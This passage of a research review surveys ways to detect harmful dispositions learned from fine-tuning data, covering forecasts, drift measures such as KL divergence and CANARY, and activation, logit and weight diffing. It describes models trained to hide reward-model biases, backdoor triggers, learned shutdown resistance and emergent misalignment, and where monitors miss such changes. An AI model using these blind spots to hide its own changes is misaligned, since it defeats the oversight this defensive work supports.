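Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, which requires the concepts to be statistically independent. Suppose raters prefer answers with links, so that a link adds 0.5 to the reward, and β is 0.25. An answer with a link then becomes e^(0.5/0.25) = e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to an otherwise equal answer without one, so the model learns to add links whether or not anyone wanted it to.

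Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its forecasts account for 90% of the measured variation in what the model learns (R² = 0.9). Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so independent confirmation would be valuable. A high overall R² also does not show how well the method forecasts rare, harmful changes.

The examples are more relevant to unlisted dispositions. In Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, Goodfire found a group of pairs involving stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers included the scene, while the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also began to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its results on a general sycophancy test barely changed. A developer would be unlikely to write a test for either behaviour.

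Goodfire also planted a known flaw to check the method. Bhalla and colleagues altered only 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages to teach a model to mention goblins, and about half of the trained model's answers then did so. The company reports that the method identified the goblins in the data. MDF has not been tested on a mixed dataset like this one.

However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning data has single answers, with no rejected ones to compare them against. Goodfire lists this case as future work. The model's own answers could replace the rejected ones, as in the persona-vector score, but the comparison would then also pick up every harmless difference in style between the model and whoever wrote the data.

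### Asking a language model to predict

The simplest way to forecast a dataset's effect is to give the data to a language model and ask what training on it would do. Ye and colleagues tested this on their collection of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers, who had to pick an effect from a list of eight. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours.

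The 86% overstates how well the model understood the data. In 57% of trials, it named the behaviour the dataset's creators had aimed for. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and list four possible side effects without seeing any options. For 19% of the full collection, none of the four matched the target behaviour. This is encouraging, especially since part of the search that produced the collection favoured datasets whose effects a smaller model failed to predict.

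Every dataset in the collection has a side effect, so the test cannot measure how often the model would raise a false alarm. An auditor that must always name four side effects will do so even for a harmless dataset. Ye and colleagues offer the collection as a test for other forecasting methods, but they did not run MDF on it.

### Limits of any forecast without training

Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training one small Qwen model, then trained five other models on them. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. This suggests that many effects depend largely on the data, so it is reasonable to try to predict them from the data. Of the effects that language models predicted correctly, 84% appeared in all five models, compared with 53% of those they failed to predict.

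Some effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. Even a perfect forecast for such a dataset could only give the probability of an effect, and a single training run could still produce the less likely result.

A dataset's effect also depends on the training settings. *Where do LLM values come from* reports larger changes after more training on the same data, but the MDF formulas don't include the number of passes through the data or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In principle, α could account for both, but the researchers chose its value by trial and error.

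MDF also adds the same vector for every question, whereas training can produce a change that appears only in certain contexts, as with the flattery about physics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies this variation between questions by fitting a regression that predicts the alignment score on each test question from the starting model's activations on that question. But fitting the regression requires scores from already fine-tuned models, so it offers little help with a disposition that nobody has seen.

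The main advantage of a forecast is that it takes less compute than training. For the panda data, MDF took 449 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-14B, while LoRA training on the full dataset took 2,519. On Gemma-3-12b, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds. However, training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a pilot run on a fifth of the panda data would take about 500 seconds on Qwen3-14B and give the developer a trained model to examine.

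## Measuring how far a model has moved after a pilot run

After a pilot run, the developer can compare the starting model with the changed copy. The simplest comparison is a drift measure, a single number for how far the copy has moved from the starting model. It usually requires no list of traits.

### KL divergence

The most common drift measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If p₀(v) is the starting model's probability for token v and p₁(v) is the trained model's, then

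KL = Σ p₁(v) · ln(p₁(v) ÷ p₀(v))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The developer averages it over the token positions in a set of neutral texts, such as answers to everyday questions. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result, so the developer has to keep to one order.

Suppose the starting model begins its answers with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and the pilot run reverses these habits. At that position,

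KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76

Now suppose that at another position the probability of a token that begins some dangerous advice rises from 0.1% to 2%, while the other tokens lose probability in proportion. Then

KL = 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.999) = 0.060 − 0.019 = 0.041

The new greeting scores about 43 times as high as the dangerous advice, even though the advice is now 20 times as likely as before. KL measures how much the probabilities changed, regardless of whether the outputs are harmful.

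Averaging over tokens can further hide a harmful change. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with versions that had no safety training. On unsafe prompts, the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of the answer, so a loss of safety might change only those tokens. In a 500-token answer, if the first five tokens have a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0, the average is only 0.01.

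### The length of the activation difference

A developer with access to the model's activations can also measure drift there. Let h₀(x) and h₁(x) be the activations of the starting model and the trained model at one layer, on the last token of prompt x. Then

drift = ‖ mean of h₁(x) − mean of h₀(x) ‖

where the double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the mean difference is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), the drift is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3.

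Nghiem and colleagues, whose seven-trait monitor missed only 1.8% of dangerous copies, tested this length and other general measures on the same saved copies.

| Measure | Dangerous copies missed (%) | Safe copies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation difference | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |
| Size of the weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| Change in 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8 | 19.9 |

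The activation length did fairly well but, like the seven-trait monitor, it depended on calibration runs with known rates of misalignment.

The result also depends on how the developer represents the activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and computed the cosine similarity between its activations before and after. For a logical inference task, the similarity at a late layer was 0.960, which suggests that little had changed, but it was only 0.557 when Chopra converted the same activations into sparse autoencoder features. For data that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the two figures were 0.980 and 0.707. The autoencoder made the changes easier to see, but by both measures the harmless logic task had moved the model further than the safety training had.

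### Two-sample tests on sampled answers

Some drift measures need only the models' answers. A two-sample test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets of answers came from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops one to check whether companies that sell access to a model are serving the published version.

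The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both models, then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Let A be the average count for two answers from the first model, B for two from the second, and C for one from each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD = A + B − 2C

If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 10, the MMD is 6. If the models were identical, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 6 or more.

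Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or code. After a single pass through the data, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Neither dataset was harmful, so a positive result after a pilot run shows little more than that the model has changed, which the developer already knew.

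Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, therefore added a tolerance for acceptable change. Their test gives each answer a behaviour score, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. A running total W starts at 1. For each new prompt, the tester multiplies W by

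(1 + φ(b₀) − φ(b₁)) ÷ e^ε

where b₀ and b₁ are the two models' scores and ε is the tolerance. The alarm sounds when W reaches 20. The chance of this happening when the true change is within the tolerance is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

Suppose φ(b₀) − φ(b₁) is 0.05 on every prompt. With ε = 0.0038, W grows by about 4.6% per prompt and passes 20 after 67 prompts. With ε = 0.076, W shrinks by about 2.7% per prompt, so the alarm never sounds.

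Richter and colleagues got these two values by comparing Llama 3 8B with itself when they changed only the sampling settings (0.0038), and with a version trained to refuse less (0.076). At the lower tolerance, the test flagged all five models they fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, and detections fell as they raised the tolerance. One of the five, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

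The test still requires a behaviour score, so the developer has to name a trait. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. The tolerance is the more useful part for an open-ended screen, because a developer could set one for any drift measure.

### Distance and harm

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well distance tracks harm. They took 1,000 prompts from a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each one. They trained four models on the reckless answers and, separately, on the safe ones. The table gives the approximate drift along their seven traits, as a fraction of the length of the model's original activations.

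| Model | Drift, reckless answers | Drift, safe answers | Misaligned after reckless answers (%) | Misaligned after safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4 | 0 |

Within each model, the reckless answers caused more drift than the safe ones, so distance gave some indication of harm. But the safe answers moved LLaMA further than the reckless answers moved any of the other three models, so no single threshold could separate the two kinds of data across all four.

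Drift can also be misleading within one model. Nghiem and colleagues found two LLaMA runs that had moved almost equally far along the main direction of drift, but 4.0% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 29.2% after training on subtly wrong professional advice.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that penalising KL divergence from the starting model during training suppresses emergent misalignment, but also makes it much harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differ from what it already does. A developer who rejected every dataset with a high KL divergence would likewise lose harmless data for such tasks.

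The direction of the change in a model's weights may matter more than its size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures how much of the change falls along the directions to which the model's safe behaviour is most sensitive. Greater overlap predicted greater damage, even for some datasets with no apparent harmful content. However, to find those directions, someone must first decide what counts as safe behaviour, so the method still relies partly on a fixed list.

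### What counts as normal drift

To interpret a drift score, a developer can compare it with the scores of benign control runs. Suppose five control runs have average KL values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is about 0.016. A common rule puts the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, here at about 0.13. (How many control runs a developer needs is a separate question, discussed under false alarms.)

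The control runs must be about as long as the pilot run. Nghiem and colleagues trained their four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. None of the models became dangerous, but an alarm based only on drift along the main direction flagged about 69% of the saved copies. When the researchers added the number of training steps as an input and included a long harmless run in the calibration data, the alarm flagged none of the copies of three models and 2.8% of Gemma's.

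The training method has to match too. In the same experiments, drift built up over about 60 steps of LoRA training but levelled off within 10 steps when the researchers trained all the weights. The subject and style of the data probably matter as well, since a dataset of rhyming recipes would look abnormal if the controls were ordinary recipes.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to remove ordinary drift. The method trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for prompts where the two models still differ. The reference model is never trained on the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so it does not learn that behaviour, and the difference rises sharply on prompts with the trigger. This suits hidden behaviours with a narrow trigger. If a disposition also affected answers to harmless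 prompts, the reference model might learn it too, and it would then not show up in the comparison.

### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to make distance a better sign of harm by removing changes of style before measuring it. The method has four steps:

1. Both models read 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. For each prompt x, the developer subtracts the starting model's activation at a middle layer from the trained model's to get Δh(x).
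2. A sparse autoencoder, trained on the starting model's activations, converts Δh(x) into features.
3. The developer sets the style features to zero. To find them, Parekh exaggerates the difference between the two models and picks the features that this suppresses most. They mostly concern formatting, punctuation and tone.
4. The autoencoder converts the remaining features back into an activation, and the developer adds up its squared entries.

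As a formula, the score is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder and mask is the third step.

Suppose one pilot run changes a style feature by 3 and a content feature by 0.1, while another changes them by 1 and 0.8. If the two features lie at right angles, the runs score 9.01 and 1.64 without the mask, so the first looks more suspicious. With the mask they score 0.01 and 0.64, so the second does.

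In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical data in which between 1% and 20% of the examples gave harmful advice. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every level, while a method that looked for harm in the model's answers found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. When Parekh replaced the harmful examples with a harmless legal persona or random tokens, CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5. This suggests that CANARY responded to harmful content rather than to change in general.

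These results come from a single-author preprint that tested only models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on one kind of harmful data. The abstract claims the result at 1% for four architectures, but the detailed results at 1% are only for the Qwen model. The others appear at 5% or 10%, and SmolLM2-1.7B reached an AUROC of only about 0.82. Its scores after clean training had a standard deviation of 578, compared with 0.59 for Qwen, so harmful runs were harder to tell apart from clean ones. With a small LoRA adapter, a common choice for cheap pilot runs, the Qwen model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86.

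The gap between contaminated and clean scores grew little as harmful data increased, which also raises doubts about what the score measures. The gap was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the average score rises in proportion to the amount of harmful data. Twenty times as much harmful data should then have widened the gap far more, unless the scores also became much more scattered.

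The AUROC of 1.000 is also weak evidence about false alarms, because Parekh compares a candidate's scores on the test prompts with those from a clean fine-tuned model and tested only two alternatives to harmful data. A developer would need to know how CANARY scores many different harmless datasets. Parekh calls the method "zero-label", but it requires a trusted starting model and at least one fine-tuned model known to be clean.

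It is unclear whether the autoencoder improves detection over plain KL. Parekh does not report KL's performance on the main task, detecting contaminated models. On a separate task, telling harmful prompts from other prompts, both methods had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the length of the raw activation difference. The autoencoder can also show which features changed.

No independent replication of CANARY seems to have been published, though *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) cites it. Parekh had not released the code when the preprint appeared in June 2026. When Parekh rewrote the harmful advice in neutral clinical language, the AUROC stayed at 1.000, but the advice was still harmful. The preprint includes no test on data that has no harmful content but still misaligns a model, such as the false facts that content filters let through.

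CANARY's low score for the legal persona may be a drawback in an open-ended screen. A low score is correct for a harmless persona, but training on old bird names also changed the model's persona, to a 19th-century one. If CANARY treats such changes as style, it could miss the kind of disposition that nobody thought to list.

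## Reading what has changed from activations, logits and weights

A drift measure shows how far a pilot run has moved the model, but not what changed. Several methods describe what changed, using words, example texts or labelled features, without a predefined list of traits. Some of these methods use the model's activations, while others use its logits or weights.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

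After a model is fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, its activations differ slightly from the original model's, even when it processes a web page about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses this difference to work out what the training was about. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), requires the original model, the fine-tuned model and ordinary web text, but not the fine-tuning data.

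Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. For each position j from the first token to the fifth, the developer averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

δ(j) = mean of [h₁(j) − h₀(j)]

where h₀ is the starting model's activation and h₁ the fine-tuned model's. The texts have nothing in common, so whatever survives the averaging is a constant shift that the model carries into every text. Later positions generally hold less information about the training.

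The developer then interprets δ(j) in two ways. The first is to translate it into words. The logit lens can do this, but a technique called Patchscope gave better results. Its prompt lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The developer replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of δ(j) and records which tokens have a high probability of coming next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, these tokens tend to name the concept δ(j) represents.

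The second way is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. The developer adds a multiple of δ(j) at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. This exaggerates the effect of the training.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced the words "stocks", "options" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

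The tests of ADL covered 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or quirk. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. An LLM judge rated between 20 and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative position as relevant to the training.

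The researchers also gave the results to GPT-5, which could send both models five prompts before describing the training. It identified the broad objective, which required only 2 points out of 5, for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% with 50 prompts but no ADL results. It scored at least 4 points for 30% of the organisms with the ADL results and 1% without them.

### Counting the tokens that training favours

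Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the change in the logits instead. Both models read the same ordinary text, and at each position the developer compares their scores for every possible next token. For a token v after a context x,

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the starting model

At each position the developer lists the K tokens with the largest increases. The score of a token is the number of lists it appears on:

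s(v) = number of contexts x in which v is among the K largest values of Δ(v, x)

The result is the set of tokens with the highest scores. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists, and setting K = 100.

This can reveal changes that nobody would notice in the model's answers. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the logit for "cake" was higher than before in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stay the same, an increase of 2.94 makes an unlikely token about 19 (e^2.94) times as likely. A token with a probability of one in a million would still almost never appear in an answer, but it could appear on most of the lists. Averaging the differences instead of counting gave noisy results or none.

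The method doesn't require access to model internals, but both models must use the same tokenizer. It also works with log-probabilities, which some companies supply to customers. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context, so the order of the differences doesn't change. But if a company supplies log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, most of the useful information is missing.

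A single list can mix several effects of training. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, enter the largest positive differences, and set everything else to zero. The computer then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to M:

M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. Suppose the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and three contexts have the rows (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1, 1). Each row is a weighted sum of two groups, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The groups' strengths in the three contexts are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

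Kocher and colleagues tried this with five groups on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words along with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, from headings in the training documents. The other two mostly contained tokens that were written alike, such as lower-case word endings.

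### One pass over 52 hidden biases

The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers try to discover what someone has trained into a model. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, reward models being the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training had then taught it to hide them. From ordinary web text, Diff Mining produced a list that included these tokens:

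| Token | Share of positions where it was among the top 100 | Related bias: reward models supposedly ... |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | (all 52 biases concern AI reward models) |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | prefer recipes that include chocolate, even inappropriately |
| decimal | 10.8% | prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
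| population | 7.7% | want a country's population given in parentheses |
| for | 7.7% | (none) |

Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. This is impressive for a method that received no hints, but they had the list of biases when they matched the tokens, and some of the matches are generous. For example, they count "Tech" as a sign that the model favors answers urging users to keep up with technological progress. A developer without the list would learn that something related to technology, chocolate and Kotlin had changed, but would still have to find out what the change was.

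The text given to the models also affects which biases appear. With text in several languages, the list contained many colour words, which relate to a supposed preference for colours in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which relate to a bias towards writing probabilities as odds. The developer would therefore need varied text, including text that resembles the situations where the model will be used.

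### Directions in the weights

Activations and logits only show changes that the chosen text brings out. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves, which contain every change that training made. They subtract the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get a matrix ΔW, then break it down by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

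The terms are in order of size, so σ₁ is the largest. If a is the input to this part of the network, training has changed its output by

ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Suppose σ₁ is 3, σ₂ is 0.5, and an input has a projection of 1 on each of v₁ and v₂. The output moves 3 units along u₁ and 0.5 along u₂, so u₁ is the better place to look for what the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

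A direction is a list of numbers, so the developer still needs text to interpret it. The developer runs the fine-tuned model on a large collection of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The developer then reads the conversations that produced these values.

The same records can be used to flag new inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Depending on how the backdoor had been trained, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, and at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations. It worked better on models trained with LoRA, perhaps because LoRA confines the weight change to a few directions.

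The false alarm rate also has a mathematical upper limit. If n conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of any new record is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation may set several records at once.

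Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to see what it would find without a target. All three had many record-setting conversations in which users tried to get around the model's safety rules. Others involved marketing strategies (OLMo and Llama), equations (Llama) and Chinese ideology (Qwen). OLMo and Qwen also had a surprising number of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

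OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the result. "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of its record-setting conversations but only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data, where they traced it to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. This confirms that the method can recover a small part of a large dataset from the weights. But they had to group the conversations with a language model, which was noisy, and then confirm the groups with keyword searches. The method also misses any behaviour that none of the conversations they examined triggers.

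### Ranking sparse autoencoder features

CANARY uses a sparse autoencoder to score the change, whereas Wang and colleagues used one to discover the toxic persona. Their autoencoder has about 2.1 million features and reads the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test prompts, averaged each feature's activity, and ranked the features by how much that average had increased after fine-tuning.

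The features that increased most don't necessarily cause the misbehaviour, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent, then read the texts that activated each one most strongly.

The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activation but had the strongest effect on misalignment. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one that activates on long passages of deliberately bad advice. None of the ten is about health, law or car maintenance, the subjects of the training data.

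However, this search depended on knowing the problem, because the researchers chose prompts that bring out misalignment and used a misalignment grader to pick the features. They also ranked the features by how much they increased on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could find them by reading roughly 100 descriptions, but Wang and colleagues don't know how well they could tell which features matter without a known behaviour to test.

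Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four openly available models with a better control. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers in the same field. The data contained no answers that safety classifiers had flagged as dangerous. The change in feature i is

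Δᵢ = mean activity of i in the misaligned copy − mean activity of i in the aligned copy

Both copies have learned about medicine, for example, so most of the effect of the subject cancels out.

The researchers examined the 200 features with the largest increases in each field. Most were unrelated to alignment and reflected things like conversation structure or the presence of a particular token. They read the descriptions and picked 25 to 39 features per model that suggested manipulation, sarcasm, attempts to bypass restrictions or similar themes, then used these features to steer the aligned copies.

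| Model | Features picked | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

About one in five of the chosen features caused misalignment. A feature's rank didn't predict the strength of its effect, so a developer can't save time by reading only the top few. The descriptions were more useful than the ranking, since the chosen features caused coherent misalignment at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6% in the three models reported, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for features drawn at random from the same top 200.

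But the researchers knew from earlier work to check for sarcasm and attempts to bypass restrictions. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective and may have missed features whose descriptions don't sound like misalignment. Missing such features is the main difficulty for an open-ended screen. Before anyone had linked sarcasm to emergent misalignment, a reviewer might have dismissed a sarcasm feature as a matter of tone.

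An increase in a feature's activation also doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 features known to cause misalignment, then fine-tuned the models on them. 21 of the features became more active, and 8 rose enough to enter the top 200, but training on these human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned. A screen that treated these features as proof of misalignment would have raised false alarms.

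An autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning can show that existing features have become stronger or weaker, but it may have no feature for something new. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features from the models before and after fine-tuning together, so some features can belong to only one model. Wang and colleagues think that longer fine-tuning may require this approach. Crosscoders take a lot of compute, though, and Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that had to correct flaws in the method. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models with different architectures and compared Llama with Qwen, but a developer screening data doesn't need this because a pilot run doesn't change the model's architecture.

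### Traces that fade in mixed data

Minder and colleagues see their success as a warning about model organisms, which researchers usually train on examples that all concern the same thing. They think this is why the traces are so easy to find. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context.

To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ(j) with the corresponding part from the starting model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the constant shift had been helping the model predict them. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models. One would expect both changes from overfitting, although a small Gemma model didn't show the second.

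They then mixed web text into the training data, keeping the number of documents with false facts at 40,000. Adding only 4,000 web texts made the traces considerably weaker, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. In a small Llama model, the traces almost disappeared with 4,000 web texts, but partly because the model had learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

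Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the false facts about cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture of cake documents and web texts, and gave an agent more useful information. Diff Mining probably benefits from counting small increases that steering would not bring out. But the comparison covers one small model and one subject, and even the most diluted mixture had only two web texts for each cake document. A dataset that was 5% harmful would have 19 ordinary examples for each harmful one.

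Mixing in web text also often raised the scores of tokens related to pornography. Kocher and colleagues suggest that this happened because the web text contains vulgar language, or because the extra training undid some of the model's earlier restraint. A developer who saw such tokens after a pilot run might reject the fine-tuning data, even though ordinary web text had caused them.

This objection matters less for screening than for claims about auditing finished models, because the developer decides what goes into the pilot run and doesn't have to dilute the candidate data. Customers often submit narrow datasets, which leave the clearest traces. But a dataset may already be a mixture, and training on fewer examples also weakened the traces, which is a disadvantage for a short pilot run.

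A feature that the developer already knows can be far more sensitive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was malicious code or bad health advice, but the models did not show misalignment on the test prompts until the share reached 75% for code and 25% for health. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, although that model scored zero for misalignment on the same test. The early increase was a useful warning here, unlike in the experiment with web documents, but a developer who watches one named feature is again screening for a fixed trait.

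### Topic and disposition

A developer screening financial data already knows that it is about finance, and needs to know what will spread beyond that topic. If ADL returns "stocks" and "investments", the developer learns nothing new, and would probably see much the same words after training on prudent advice. The Midjourney result and most of the tokens from the auditing game have the same weakness. These methods were built for people who have a model but not its training data, and who therefore learn something when they find the topic.

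The published scores don't always separate the two. For the six models with emergent misalignment, Minder and colleagues gave an agent 2 points if it named either the topic or the bad advice. To score higher, it had to name both, as well as the general misalignment. Using the ADL results alone, agents reliably detected the bad training data or the odd behaviour in three of the six. In the financial example, the agent concluded that the model recommended extreme risks even in answer to questions unrelated to finance. That is a disposition, but the agent could also question the model, so its conclusion may not have come from the activations alone. Kocher and colleagues report no results for a model with emergent misalignment.

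Subliminal learning provides better evidence for both methods. For the model that acquired a preference for cats by training on numbers, ADL produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and Diff Mining produced "cats", "kitten" and "furry". This trait is a preference as well as a topic, and the words came from the change in the model rather than the visible content of the data.

This preference is easier to detect because it has an obvious vocabulary. A habit of discouraging users from asking anyone else for advice has no word like "kitten" that would become more likely in every context. But Diff Mining can sometimes pick up a manner of writing. When Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which reflect how the model approaches a problem, whatever the problem is about.

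The autoencoder experiments come closest to describing a disposition. The features represent ways of behaving, such as sarcasm, manipulation and a toxic character, and steering with them changed the models' behaviour. Vetter and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the original experiment's in one respect, because their aligned copies were trained on the same subjects as the misaligned ones.

The same control could help the other methods. A developer could use ADL or Diff Mining to compare the pilot run with a benign control run on the same subject, instead of with the starting model. Suppose a pilot run on risky financial advice moves the model 2.0 units along a finance direction and 0.4 along a recklessness direction, while a control run on prudent advice moves it 1.9 and −0.1. The pilot run's main change from the starting model is in finance, but it differs from the control run by only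 0.1 in finance and by 0.5 in recklessness.

This extends the work of Vetter and colleagues, and its value would depend on finding a suitable control, since a customer's dataset doesn't come with a matching harmless one. Fine-tuning the starting model on its own answers to the customer's prompts could serve as a control. Comparing the two runs would cancel much of the effect of the subject matter, but not the effect of differences in style between the model's answers and the customer's.

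## Comparing the model's answers before and after training

Behavioural diffing is model diffing that uses only the models' answers. The developer gives the same prompts to the model before and after training, then looks for systematic differences in the answers. This requires no access to activations or weights, so it also works on models offered only as a service. The results are plain sentences about behaviour, such as "the new model gives shorter answers", and the developer doesn't have to list the behaviours beforehand.

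Reading thousands of pairs of answers takes too long for a person, so a language model does most of the reading. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to read small batches of pairs and propose differences between the two sets of answers, such as how formal they were. Other language models scored new pairs on each proposed difference. GPT-4o then looked for further differences in the pairs where the existing list didn't distinguish the two answers.

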